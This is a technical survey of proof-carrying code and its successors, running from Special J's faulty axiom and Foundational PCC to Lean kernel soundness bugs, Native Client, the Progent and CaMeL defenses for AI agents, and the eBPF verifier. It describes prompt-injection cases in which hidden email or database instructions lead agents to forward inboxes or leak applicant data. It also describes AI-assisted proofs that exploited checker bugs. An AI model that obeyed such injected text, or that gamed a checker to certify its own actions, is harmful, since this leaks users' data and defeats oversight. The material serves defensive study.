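*Oracle-Based Checking of Untrusted Software* (Necula, 2001) reports that the oracles were 15% of the size of the machine code, for Java programs of up to 100,000 lines. It also describes the oracles as more than ten times smaller than the corresponding proofs, which would make those proofs larger than the code. That does not fit the earlier figure of 10–40%, so the two measurements probably involved different programs or proof formats. Wu and colleagues put the oracles at about an eighth of the size of the code, but call the figure somewhat misleading because it leaves out a Java class file that Special J also sent the consumer. That file describes the types of every procedure. Even so, size was probably no longer a serious obstacle to certifying type safety.

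Complaints about size continued for other properties. *Programs from Proofs* (2017) describes certificates as often too large for PCC to be efficient in practice, and proposes sending no certificate at all. The producer instead rewrites the program so that a cheap analysis can see that it is safe. Suppose the rule is that a program must never release a lock it does not hold, and the program is

`if a { take lock }; work; if a { release lock }`

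An analysis that follows the lock but ignores `a` cannot exclude the case where the program skips the first step and performs the last. The producer uses a more expensive analysis to establish that this never happens, and rewrites the program as

`if a { take lock; work; release lock } else { work }`

The lightweight analysis now succeeds, but `work` appears twice, so a larger program offsets some of the reduction in proof size. The consumer also needs a suitable analysis for each property, whereas a PCC checker can handle any property its logic can express.

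### What the consumer has to trust

The trusted base of a PCC system has four main parts, and a mistake in any of them can let unsafe code through:

- The proof checker might accept an invalid step.
- The verification-condition generator, which computes the formula to be proved, might compute one that is too weak.
- The axioms and rules might include a false one, from which a producer can derive false conclusions by valid steps.
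- The machine model, which describes what each instruction does, might differ from the real processor.

Wu and colleagues counted about 26,000 lines that the consumer had to trust in Necula's oracle-based system: 23,000 in the verification-condition generator, 1,400 in the LF proof checker, 800 in the interpreter that follows the oracle and 700 in the axioms about types. The small proof checker that made PCC attractive was about 5% of that total. The machine model was built into the generator's code.

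Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003), in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, put Special J at 36,000 lines of code, including the software that every running Java program needs, and ordinary Java systems at 50,000 to 200,000. They cite a finding that early browsers with Java averaged one security-relevant bug per 3,000 lines. At that rate, Special J would have had about 12 such bugs and the largest Java system about 67. The rate came from hurried first versions of browsers, so the absolute numbers mean little. PCC still left the consumer with much less code to trust, though too much for a person to read carefully in full.

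### The false rule in Special J

One of Special J's rules about types was wrong. *A Type-Preserving Compiler Infrastructure* (League, 2002) calls it a "faulty axiom" and a major security hole that went undetected for more than three years. Wu and colleagues credit League and his co-authors with demonstrating the flaw. *Prototyping Proof Carrying Code*, by Wildmoser, Nipkow and colleagues, cites it as evidence that getting such rules right is not trivial.

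The flaw concerned the way Java programs call methods, the procedures that belong to a class of objects. Each object contains the address of a table that lists its methods. To convert an object `x` to text, the compiled code looks up the method `toString` in the table and hands `x` to it:

`table = x.vtbl; m = table.toString; m(x)`

Special J's rules recorded that `x` belonged to the general class `Object` and that `m` was a method for that class. If another variable `y` also belonged to `Object`, the rules allowed the call `m(y)`.

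That call can let an attacker overwrite memory. In League's example, `x` belongs to a more specific class, `Ref`, whose objects contain the address of an array, and its `toString` writes a number into that array. The object `y` belongs to the class `Int` and has an ordinary integer in the same position. When the program calls `m(y)`, the method treats the integer as an address and writes there. The attacker can pick the location by choosing the integer.

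The proof checker correctly applied the rules it had been given, but those rules wrongly allowed `m(y)`. A normal Java compiler never generates `m(y)`, which may be why nobody ran into the problem by accident. Only somebody looking for mistakes in the rules would have found it. League's compiler avoids the problem by giving the object `x` its own private type, so that `m` accepts only `x`.

### Foundational PCC

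Andrew Appel's group at Princeton set out to remove both the verification-condition generator and the axioms about types. In Foundational PCC, a proof may start only from basic logic, arithmetic and a description of the processor. The description states exactly what each instruction changes. Let `r` and `m` be the registers and memory before an instruction, and `r′` and `m′` the same afterwards. The instruction that adds registers `j` and `k` and puts the sum in register `i` is

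`r′(i) = r(j) + r(k) ∧ (r′(x) = r(x) for every x other than i) ∧ m′ = m`

An instruction that breaks the safety policy has no permitted next state, as with the imaginary processor of 1996, but the theorem now refers directly to the machine code. Rules about types still help the producer, but the producer must prove each one from the processor description, which would have been impossible for Special J's rule because it was false.

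Appel and colleagues cut the consumer's trusted base to 2,668 lines. The proof checker, written in C without libraries so that a person can inspect even its machine code, accounts for 803. Another 1,465, more than half the total, describe the Sparc processor, and the rest define logic, arithmetic and safety. Appel and colleagues regard "is the proved theorem meaningful?" as the most important question in connecting the system to the real world, since a perfect checker is useless if it checks the wrong theorem.

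The producer's work grew considerably. By 2001 the team at Princeton University had about thirty thousand lines of machine-checked proofs and was still working out how to handle changes to values already stored in memory, a basic feature of most programming languages. The team wanted each type to depend on a table of the types allowed at every memory address, so that it could describe these changes safely. A type would then contain a table of types, and the set of all types would have to be larger than itself. The problem "had us stumped for over a year", as Appel puts it. The team then found a tentative solution, which was to replace the types in the table with code numbers. The processor description also covered only part of the Sparc and left out floating-point numbers.

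The early proofs were about 1,000 times as large as the programs, so a 100-kilobyte program would have needed a proof of about 100 megabytes. Wu and colleagues made the proofs smaller by having the producer first send a set of rules, with proofs that the rules are sound. They illustrated this with a tiny language in which a program is safe if its result is even. The rule "even plus even is even" has a proof, so the checker installs it and can apply it to any number of programs. The checker would refuse the rule "even plus odd is even", which has no proof and would allow the unsafe program `4 + 3`. Support for such rules added 366 lines of trusted code.

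Wildmoser and colleagues took a less radical approach. They kept a verification-condition generator and used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove it sound. Their theorem still assumes, among other things, that the rules of the safety logic are correct for the machine, but it states exactly what someone must prove to justify those rules. This approach might have been more practical for a product, since the producer could keep using familiar kinds of formulas.

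Necula describes Foundational PCC as placing almost the entire burden of verification on the producer. This was a questionable trade-off for PCC, because automating the proofs was already among its most serious problems. The trade-off looks better today because AI provers reduce the producer's work, while the consumer still has the smaller trusted base.

### Behaviour outside the machine model

A processor can also do things that its description omits. *The Weird Machines in Proof-Carrying Code* (Vanegue, 2014) analyses how an attacker might use such gaps. A "weird machine" is a computation that an attacker assembles from behaviour that the specification does not cover. For example, an error partway through a block of instructions can stop the rest from running, and a proof that assumes the whole block ran does not cover the resulting states. On some processors, whether an instruction takes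 effect also depends on internal state that the description may leave out.

Vanegue also objects that two different programs can satisfy the same proof, a limit Necula and Lee had acknowledged, and recommends combining PCC with signatures. He considers Foundational PCC harder to attack because its descriptions of instructions cover what stays unchanged as well as what changes. He leaves a complete definition of weird machines and an example to future work, so the paper identifies a type of risk but doesn't show how often anyone could exploit it.

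### Soundness bugs in proof checkers

A proof checker is unsound if it accepts a proof of a false statement. An agent that found just one such proof could certify any action, because every statement follows from a contradiction.

Lean had two bugs of this kind in July 2026, both in its proof-checking kernel. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the release note from Lean (2026), an attacker could use it only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had cruder ways to cheat. The bug did not affect comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for proofs that may be dishonest.

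On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture states that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean accepted the disproof, although it was wrong. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces the error to a missing check in Lean's kernel. For certain type definitions, the kernel built an auxiliary definition that dropped some of the supplied arguments, and it never checked those arguments. Three days after the disproof appeared, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, and Lean's developers proposed a fix within an hour.

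The disproof also passed nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language. Nanoda checked the arguments that Lean's kernel missed, but it had an unrelated bug. The disproof was designed to exploit both bugs by hiding its error in an expression that Lean's kernel skipped and the old nanoda accepted. The copy of nanoda was a week old, and a fix for its bug already existed. Kumar thinks the timing of the two discoveries was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

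Experts drew different lessons from this. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) says he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He compares storing proofs for a second check to towing a spare car that also breaks down, and blames designs that put too much into the kernel. De Moura replies that independent checking still works, since the false proof needed two different bugs, but that users must keep both checkers up to date. His account suggests that a current version of nanoda would have rejected the false proof. That supports using two checkers, but the case also shows that an AI-assisted search can get past both when one is out of date.

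Errors can also occur outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in Lean's function for extracting pieces of text. The bug let Lean display a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as correct, although the kernel's logic was sound. The security company found it while testing GPT-5.6 on code review.

None of this makes machine-checked mathematics unreliable in general. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, reports that three have since been retracted because of a sign error, and that none of the three had Lean code. The post still advises running some tests before relying on Lean code that an AI wrote.

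Mathematicians have time for such tests. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that anyone who reviewed Kumar's disproof, including the AI model Claude, could see that it was a cheat. Its author is betting that within a year a false proof will survive both human and AI scrutiny. The same post notes that Kumar used the disproof to launch a company whose product relies on a verified checker he co-wrote. That gave him a commercial interest in making Lean look bad, but the bug was real.

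A program that checks a proof before letting an agent make a payment must finish in seconds, whereas checking a proof in a paper can take weeks. A payment is also harder to reverse than a paper is to retract. The prover may try thousands of proofs and keep whichever one the checker accepts, which could be one that exploits a flaw in the checker. A compiler that writes proofs by a fixed method does not search for flaws in this way.

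The consumer can reduce the danger by accepting only proofs that use a small part of logic. Proving that a payment fits a budget takes simple arithmetic and a few cases. It doesn't require new type definitions or programs that run while Lean processes the proof, and both of July's kernel bugs depended on such programs. A checker for this part of logic could be closer in size to Princeton's 803 lines than to Lean's kernel, and a consumer could run two of them. Agents couldn't use some of the more powerful methods of proof, which matters little for payments but more for actions that involve new code.

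### What an agent adds to the trusted base

Even with a perfect checker, anyone relying on an agent's certificates would have to trust more than Appel's group did. The largest addition is a model of every tool the agent uses, which plays the same role as the processor description. The Princeton group needed 1,465 lines to describe part of one processor, whose manufacturer had published a manual. An agent may use dozens of tools, and few companies describe their services as precisely as a processor manual does.

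A false statement in a tool model has the same effect as Special J's false rule. Suppose an agent pays a hotel 1,100 EUR, receives no reply, and sends the request again. The tool model treats a repeated request as harmless because the payment provider is supposed to recognise duplicates. The agent proves that total spending remains 1,100 EUR, within the 2,000 EUR limit, and the checker correctly accepts the proof. If the provider charges twice, the customer pays 2,200 EUR.

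The agent's isolation also becomes part of the trusted base, because an agent with another route to the internet can act without a certificate. The checker needs protection too. Lean's first July bug was useful only to an attacker whose program shared a process with the kernel, so the consumer should check an agent's proofs in a separate process that the agent's code cannot reach.

If the checker runs on somebody else's computer, the consumer must also trust that computer's hardware. In remote attestation, a chip computes a fingerprint of the running software and signs it with a secret key, and the consumer compares the fingerprint with the expected one. This fails if the key leaks, the chip has a flaw, or the approved software was faulty. Necula and Lee had advertised that a consumer could validate a PCC program without cryptography or an outside authority. Attestation requires both, since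 the consumer has to trust the chip's maker in order to trust the signature.

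## Cheaper ways to trust code and agents

Proof-carrying code (PCC) had to compete with simpler ways of trusting a stranger's program. Most guaranteed less, but they required less from producers and consumers, and one was nearly as fast as PCC. Similar methods now compete with certificates for AI agents.

### The rivals and their costs

| Method | What it guarantees | Main cost | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
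| Signature | The code comes from the holder of a particular key, and nobody has changed it since | Managing keys, and the harm if the signer is careless or dishonest | Producer and user |
| App-store review | A reviewer found nothing forbidden | Staff time and delay | Store and producer |
| Separate processes | The processor keeps the program out of other programs' memory | Time lost in switching between processes | User |
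| Software fault isolation | The code cannot write or jump outside its own area of memory | Slower code | User |
| Memory-safe language | The code cannot misuse memory, if the compiler is correct | Rewriting old programs, and some run-time checks | Programmer and user |
| Verification by the producer | The producer has proved the code correct, and the user takes the producer's word for it | Expert work | Producer |
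| PCC | The code obeys the consumer's own policy | Writing the policy and finding the proofs | Consumer and producer |

Necula and Lee conceded that signatures would probably be faster to check than proofs and much faster to produce, but objected that anyone can sign an unsafe program as easily as a safe one. Microsoft's ActiveX, which ran signed machine code inside web pages, had this weakness. Each user had to decide whether to trust the publisher, and Yee, Sehr and colleagues (2009) report in *Native Client* that attackers commonly exploited those decisions. An honest publisher's program could also contain a flaw that let an attacker run any code, so Microsoft kept a list of programs to block.

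An app store adds a review before release and can withdraw an app or ban its developer afterwards. A reviewer can recognise a fraudulent shop, which no PCC policy of the 1990s covered, although the review does not establish what the app will do in every situation.

Operating systems protect ordinary programs from each other by running them in separate processes, each with its own memory. *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation* (1993) argued that switching between processes takes too long for components that call each other constantly. It proposed keeping the untrusted component in the same process and modifying its machine code so that it could not write or jump outside its own area of memory. This works for any programming language.

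Memory-safe languages prevent most of the memory errors that PCC's policies targeted. Kolosick, Narayan and colleagues cite studies from 2019 and 2020 that trace about 70% of critical vulnerabilities to such errors. Switching to a safe language therefore removed much of the reason for a proof.

### The speed comparison of 1996

Necula and Lee ran equivalent versions of their four packet filters on a recording of 200,000 packets from a busy university network. The standard method of the time, the Berkeley Packet Filter, interpreted each filter one instruction at a time and checked every memory access. It was about ten times slower than PCC. Fault isolation ran machine code directly, with added checks, and PCC was only about 25% faster.

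Little time was at stake in either case. PCC recovered the 1.71 milliseconds it spent checking the TCP filter's proof after 1,200 packets against the Berkeley filter and 28,000 against fault isolation, so the saving per packet was

`1.71 ms / 1,200 ≈ 1.4 microseconds` against the interpreter, and

`1.71 ms / 28,000 ≈ 0.06 microseconds` against fault isolation.

At the network's average of 1,000 packets a second, PCC saved about 0.14% of the processor's time in the first case and 0.006% in the second.

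Processors then became much faster, but so did networks. A 3.5 GHz processor has 20 times the clock rate of the one in the experiment. If it did the same work in a twentieth of the time and handled a million packets a second, interpreting the filter would use about 7 percentage points more of the processor's time than PCC, which is worth avoiding. Fault isolation would use only about 0.3 percentage points more.

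A just-in-time compiler could remove most of the interpreter's disadvantage. It translates the filter into machine code once, when the system loads it, just as PCC checks the proof once. Necula and Lee knew that other researchers were doing this, but objected that compiling was slow to start and complicated, especially with serious optimization. Faster processors weakened the objection about starting time. The consumer still had to trust the compiler as well, but the compiled filter was slower than PCC mostly because of its run-time checks.

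The comparison favored fault isolation in one respect: to make fault isolation work, Necula and Lee let the filter read the whole 2,048-byte block that contained a packet, even past the packet's end. They also considered memory protection too weak a guarantee in general, since fault isolation could not enforce a rule like the one in their example of tags and data words. A consumer who needed such a rule had a good reason to choose PCC. One who only wanted to protect memory would gain about 25% in speed from PCC but would need a proof from every producer.

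### Fault isolation in the browser

Google built fault isolation into its Chrome browser as Native Client, which let web pages run machine code for Intel-compatible processors. Yee and colleagues say it applies the idea of proof-carrying code, because the producer does the hard work and the consumer runs only a small validator, written in fewer than 600 C statements.

Instructions on these processors vary in length, so a program that jumps into the middle of one may execute a different instruction that the validator never saw. Native Client therefore divides the code into 32-byte blocks, and no instruction may cross a block boundary. Before any jump to a computed address, the program must clear the last five bits of that address:

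`and %eax, 0xffffffe0`

`jmp *%eax`

A jump to address 1,000, for example, goes instead to 992, which is a multiple of 32 and so the start of a block. The validator reads the code from beginning to end, rejects forbidden instructions, and confirms that every computed jump has this form. The processor's memory-protection hardware keeps reads and writes inside the program's area.

The code's layout thus replaces a separate proof. Producers needed only a modified compiler, which Google made by changing fewer than 1,000 lines of existing tools. Moving an 11,000-line video decoder to Native Client took about 20 extra lines. The average slowdown on a standard set of benchmarks was under 5%, with a worst case of about 13%. *Adapting Software Fault Isolation to Contemporary CPU Architectures*, by Sehr, Muth and colleagues, later reported average slowdowns of under 5% on ARM processors and 7% on 64-bit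 Intel-compatible ones.

The validator could still have bugs. The Register (2011) reports that Greg Morrisett, who had helped invent typed assembly language, was particularly worried about this. Entrants in a contest that Google ran in 2009 did find bugs in Native Client, but Morrisett later called the system "pretty robust".

Native Client's eventual problem was that other browsers did not adopt it. Google introduced a portable version, PNaCl, in 2013. *Goodbye PNaCl, Hello WebAssembly!* (Nelson, 2017) announced its removal from ordinary web pages, citing low usage and WebAssembly's support across browsers. WebAssembly is a compact low-level code that the browser validates, compiles and confines to memory set aside for it. *Bringing the Web Up to Speed with WebAssembly* (Rossberg, Titzer and colleagues, 2018) reports that it was available in all major browsers by 2018.

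In early tests, seven of 24 benchmark programs ran within 10% of the speed of ordinary machine code, and almost all took less than twice as long. Web developers accepted slowdowns of this size in exchange for code that ran everywhere, so PCC's 25% speed advantage over fault isolation would probably not have persuaded many of them to use it.

Necula also turned to run-time checks. CCured, which he and colleagues at Berkeley presented in 2002, makes existing C programs memory-safe. It analyses how a program uses each pointer, a variable that holds a memory address. If the program only follows a pointer to a single object, CCured can usually show that this is safe and adds almost no run-time checking. If the program moves the pointer along an array, CCured stores the array's limits with it and inserts a test before each use. The programmer does not have to prove anything, and where the analysis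 fails, the program runs more slowly instead of being rejected. In 2006 Necula co-wrote the paper on XFI, which protects a system by adding run-time guards to machine code.

### Verification without shipping the proof

Developers did use formal proof in these years to show that their software was correct, but they checked the proofs themselves and distributed only the software.

CompCert, a C compiler for embedded systems that need high reliability, comes with a machine-checked proof that the code it produces behaves as the source program says. Its developers proved this once for every program the compiler accepts, so it does not attach a proof to each program it compiles. AbsInt has sold commercial licences for CompCert since 2015. The seL4 kernel's developers also did their proof once, which took 11 person-years, and a machine does not check that proof before running the kernel.

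Verified cryptography has probably reached the most people. Project Everest (2025), a collaboration that began at Microsoft Research, reports that its verified code is in Firefox, the Linux kernel and Python. About 17 of the cryptographic algorithms in Mozilla's security library come from the project. Since 2021, its verified code has also checked the headers of every network message in the system that connects virtual machines on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

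These users received readable C or assembly code. Project Everest says this let engineers with no verification experience gain confidence in the code by reviewing it as usual, and maintain it themselves if the researchers left. Performance mattered too, and Microsoft's product teams would accept at most a 2% loss in network throughput. A small trusted base was desirable but did not always decide adoption. The tool that translated the verified programs into C was unverified.

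PCC would have let Mozilla's users check the proofs on their own computers, but they had little reason to, because they already trusted Mozilla to supply the whole browser, and Mozilla knew the researchers. Repeating the work would also have been slow, since a full build of the project's code and proofs takes about two hours on a server with 24 threads. PCC was designed for code from strangers, but most verified software passes between organisations that know each other, and a signature is enough to show that nobody has altered it on the way.

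Run-time checks were useful even for verified code. A proof might assume that a caller always supplies a large enough block of memory, but most callers are unverified C programs. So the developers turned many of these assumptions into tests that run each time a program calls the verified code.

### Sandboxes and human approval for agents

For agents, the equivalent of fault isolation is a sandbox with limited access to files and networks. It works well for an agent that writes and tests a program, because the work can stay inside until someone reviews it. But an agent that sends payments or email has to act outside the sandbox. Yee and colleagues recommended Native Client for pure computation and left out network connections, but much of an agent's usefulness comes from such connections.

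An agent can ask the user to approve each of these actions before taking it. This requires no formal rule, and a person can recognise a suspicious request that no rule covers. But reviewing requests takes the user's attention, and an agent that asks about every step saves little work. ActiveX also relied on users to decide whom to trust, with poor results.

### Permission rules

Designers of permission systems try to prompt users for approval less often. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) places a program between an agent and its tools to check every tool call against a list of rules. The main threat it addresses is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads.

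In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The email tells the agent to summarize the user's recent emails and post the summary on the chat service Slack. One of those recent emails contains the attacker's instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. By then, the rule for Slack is

`allow send_slack_msg when to = alice`

No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the attempt, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

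An AI model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Write `A(P)` for the set of tool calls that policy `P` allows. An automated solver tests whether a proposed policy `P′` satisfies

`A(P′) ⊆ A(P)`

If a new policy only removes permissions, Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise, the change needs approval. An attacker who deceives the model that writes the rules therefore cannot gain a new permission unless the approver agrees. In the tests, only 6% of changes needed approval.

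On AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, Progent reduced successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% without making the agent noticeably less useful, and on a second test, ASB, from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests, the researchers automatically approved every proposed policy change to represent a careless user. The low rates therefore show that the model wrote good rules, but they barely test the guarantee, which depends on someone refusing bad changes. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded.

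*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that hostile text could lead Progent to loosen its own rules, and that hand-written policies are prone to error. The solver addresses part of the first objection, as long as approvers pay attention. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent also does not check what the agent tells the user or stop attacks that stay within the permissions the task needs, such as tricking the agent into preferring the attacker's product among valid options.

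### CaMeL and the price of a fixed plan

CaMeL, a 2025 design, changes the agent itself. One AI model receives only the user's request and writes a short program that specifies which tools to call. A second model, with no access to tools, handles emails, web pages and other untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program, records where each piece of data came from, and can apply rules about where data may go.

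This resembles Native Client's control of jumps. Untrusted text may affect which branch of the program runs, but it cannot add a new tool call. CaMeL therefore has difficulty with the user's request to do whatever Alice's email says, because the planning model has to write the program without reading the email. Progent can handle the request if someone approves the extra permissions.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on systems in which one agent delegates work to others. They gave every agent its own CaMeL protection and asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The applicant database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outsider. The first two agents safely handled this text as data. The coordinating agent then included the summary, which contained the instruction, in its request to the messaging agent.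 The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to the outsider.

Each agent had kept to its own plan, but the system as a whole had not. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. Their results, averaged over five AI models, were:

| Protection | Successful attacks | Change in success on ordinary tasks |
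|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9% | – |
| CaMeL for each agent | 0.2% | −21.6 points |
| CaMeL with separate channels | 0.0% | −24.8 points |

The attack column comes from a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, and the usefulness column comes from a set of industrial maintenance tasks. Giving each agent CaMeL reduced usefulness less for the two strongest models, by 13.4 points. Attack rates also varied widely around the average. Without protection, 36.1% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and none succeeded against GPT-5.5, so on this test CaMeL could only make GPT-5.5 less useful. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that in other tests, stronger attacks adapted to the target have succeeded against every leading model.

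### When a proof for each action is worth having

Many useful rules need no proof from the agent. A program can compare a payment with a spending limit, or a recipient with an approved list, in far less time than an agent needs to find a proof. Even in the travel contract that illustrates Proof-Carrying Contracts, the booking tool could simply evaluate

`spent + price ≤ 2000 ∧ rating(h) ≥ 7`

and it would reach the same decisions about the hotels. Somebody still has to make sure that this test is right for every result the tool can produce. The tool's supplier can prove that once and keep the proof, as the developers of verified cryptography do.

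Some rules take more reasoning, but the consumer may be able to do it without help. Progent's solver settles a question about all possible tool calls each time the policy changes. PCC left the search for a proof to the producer because it took too much computation for the consumer, but for simple policies it often no longer does. However, the consumer then has to trust the solver, a much larger program than a proof checker.

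A proof of each action adds most to run-time checks when stopping halfway would do harm. Suppose an agent writes a script that pays refunds to 300 customers from a fixed fund. If the amounts are on a list, a program can add them up before the first payment. But if the script calculates each refund from the customer's reply, nobody knows the total in advance. A run-time check would protect the fund by stopping the script when the money ran out, perhaps after 240 customers, and the other 60 would get nothing. A proof could show beforehand that the fund is large enough whatever the customers reply.

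Rules about secrets are another case. A message reveals an employee's salary if the message would have been different had the salary been different, and you can't tell that from a single message. CaMeL tracks where data came from instead, so a strict rule would block any message that used the salary file. A proof could show that one such message is harmless, for example because it reports only how many employees the file lists.

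## Linux packet filters: the original use, thirty years later

The Linux kernel still does the job on which Necula and Lee first demonstrated PCC, which is to accept small programs from outside and establish that each one is safe before running it. The programs now come in the eBPF format. Developers extended this format beyond packet filtering more than a decade ago (Alden 2024, *Modernizing BPF for the next 10 years*), and eBPF programs now also trace performance problems, enforce security rules and help schedule the processor's work. A part of the kernel called the verifier receives each program without a proof and searches for the safety argument itself.

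### How the verifier searches

The verifier steps through a program one instruction at a time without running it, and follows both branches of each conditional jump. It records the kind of value in each register, such as a number or the address of a packet. For a number, it also records the lowest and highest possible values and any bits whose values are certain. It rejects the program if the recorded range of addresses for any memory access includes one that is not permitted.

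As with PCC's proofs, the number of paths can double at every conditional jump. To limit the work, the verifier drops a path that reaches an instruction in a state that an earlier, safe path already covers. It also rejects any program that takes more than a million steps to check. Even a fairly short program can exceed that limit if the verifier can drop too few of its paths.

Loops are a particular problem because the verifier explores them one iteration at a time. Zingerman (2026), in *SCEV-based Loop Analysis for the BPF Verifier*, describes an extension that would avoid this for simple loops such as

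`i = 0; while (i < 1000) { ...; i++; }`

The extension infers that `i` grows by one per iteration and analyses the body once for all values from 0 to 999. In effect, it finds the loop invariant that a PCC producer would have supplied. In a test on 6,705 programs, 382 needed more than 10,000 steps, and the extension cut the work by more than half for 89 of those. But it made the verifier reject 38 programs it had accepted before. Zingerman presents it as work in progress.

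### Safe programs rejected and unsafe ones accepted

Separate ranges for each register can't express how two registers are related. Nelson, Wang and Torlak, in *A proof-carrying approach to building correct and flexible in-kernel verifiers*, give a short example. Register `r0` holds the address of an eight-byte array and `r2` holds an arbitrary number:

`r1 = r2; if r1 >= 8 goto out; r0 = r0 + r2; write one byte at r0`

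The program is safe, because `r2` equals `r1` and the write happens only if `r1` is below 8. But after the test, the verifier had recorded a range of 0 to 7 for `r1` and no limit for `r2`, so it rejected the program. Linux developers fixed this case by making the verifier track which registers are equal, but programs that depend on other relationships still failed.

Programmers find such rejections hard to repair. Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026) reproduced 235 of them in *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*. They found that the error message reports where verification stopped, which may be far from the instruction where the verifier lost the fact needed to accept the program. Developers often respond by rewriting correct code or switching off compiler optimizations until the program passes.

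The opposite mistake, accepting an unsafe program, is more dangerous. Nelson and colleagues illustrate it with a bug from 2018 in how the verifier handled a 32-bit right shift. The processor first discards everything above the lowest 32 bits and then shifts. The verifier shifted first and discarded afterwards, which can give a different result:

| Instruction | Real value of `r2` | Verifier's value |
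|---|---|---|
| Set `r2` to 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Shift left by 31 places (64-bit) | 4,294,967,296 | 4,294,967,296 |
| Shift right by 31 places (32-bit) | 0 | 2 |
| Subtract 2 | −2 | 0 |

If the program now adds `r2` to the address of an array and writes there, the verifier's record shows the write at the start of the array. The write actually occurs two bytes earlier, in memory the program is not allowed to access.

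The verifier had grown to about 10,000 lines of C by 2021. *Kernel extension verification is untenable* (Jia, Sahu and colleagues, 2023) shows that it kept growing in 2022, mostly to support new features. For example, letting the functions within an eBPF program call each other took 500 lines. The paper also reports at least 22 security-related bugs that developers fixed in the verifier in 2021 and 2022.

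Such bugs have limited who may use eBPF. Jia and colleagues report that kernel developers have rejected uses that would let unprivileged users load programs, even though the verifier would check those programs. PCC was meant for code from strangers, but Linux mostly accepts eBPF programs from users who already have special privileges. The verifier still protects these users from their own mistakes and from flawed software, but a proof is less necessary than it would be if the kernel accepted anyone's code.

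### Proofs for whole programs

In 2021, Nelson and colleagues at the University of Washington proposed limiting the kernel's role to two fixed components, a formal definition of safety and a proof checker. The search for proofs would move to user space, where ordinary programs run. Their prototype, first called ExoBPF and later Exoverifier, defined safety almost as Necula and Lee had, by requiring that an imaginary machine running the program never get stuck.

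Nelson and colleagues used Lean for the definition and the proofs, and wrote two proof generators. One tracked value ranges and known bits, as the Linux verifier does. They proved once that this method is correct, so the proof for a particular program only has to show that the method accepts it. The other generator turned the program into a large true-or-false formula and used an automated solver to show that no input could make the program misbehave. It could handle more programs, but its proofs were larger and took longer to check.

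For one example program, the general proof was 28 MB and took 7.5 seconds to check, while the part specific to the program was 8 kB and took 1.3 seconds. The kernel could check the general proof once and reuse the result, but 1.3 seconds is still more than 500 times as long as the slowest check of a packet filter in 1996. A checker for Lean proofs could be small, since one has 1,730 lines, but Nelson and colleagues still listed adding one to the Linux kernel among the barriers to adoption. They also listed the need for somebody to maintain the proof generators in Lean, a language few kernel developers know.

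*VEP* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2025), from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, takes an approach closer to the certifying compilers of the 1990s. The programmer annotates a C program with facts that the proof needs. One tool verifies the annotated program, a compiler carries the annotations into the eBPF code, and a small checker confirms the result at that level. Programmers can get programs accepted that the Linux verifier would reject, but they have to write the annotations. That work may be worthwhile for a difficult program, but it is harder to justify for the many programs that the Linux verifier already accepts without annotations.

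### BCF: a proof only when the verifier gets stuck

The eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF), from ETH Zurich, keeps the existing verifier and requires a proof only where the verifier would otherwise reject the program. Its developers showed the idea to kernel developers in September 2024. *Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement* (Sun, 2025) proposed a first set of changes to Linux in November 2025 as a request for comments. The research paper on BCF had won a best paper award at SOSP, a leading operating systems conference.

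One of Sun's examples is a program with a path that can never run. It begins with a random 32-bit number, which the code below calls `s`:

| Line | Instruction | Possible values of `w1` |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `w1 = s` | any 32-bit number |
| 2 | shift `w1` right by 31 places, copying the sign bit | 0 or −1 |
| 3 | `w1 = w1 & −134` | 0 or −134 |
| 4 | if `w1 > −1`, leave this path | −134 |
| 5 | if `w1 ≠ −136`, leave this path | none |
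| 6 | `r1 = r2` | never runs |

Line 2 fills the register with copies of one bit, so the result is either all zeros (0) or all ones (−1). The `&` in line 3 keeps only the bits that are 1 in both numbers, which leaves 0 or −134. Line 4 rules out 0. Line 5 then requires the remaining value, −134, to equal −136, so execution never reaches line 6.

The verifier can't establish this. After line 3 it has recorded that three bits of `w1` are 0, because those bits are 0 in −134, but it has lost the fact that the other 29 bits must all be equal. The number −136 also has zeros in those three places, so the verifier treats it as a possible value of `w1`. It therefore goes on to line 6, where the program copies `r2`, a register the program has never set. Without BCF, the verifier would reject the program there, with an error about `r2` that doesn't point to the problem in line 3.

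With BCF, the kernel goes back over the path and writes down what each instruction computed, without trying to simplify it. Write `t` for `(s >> 31) & −134`, where `>>` is the shift in line 2. The path can run only if some `s` satisfies

`t ≤ −1 ∧ t = −136`

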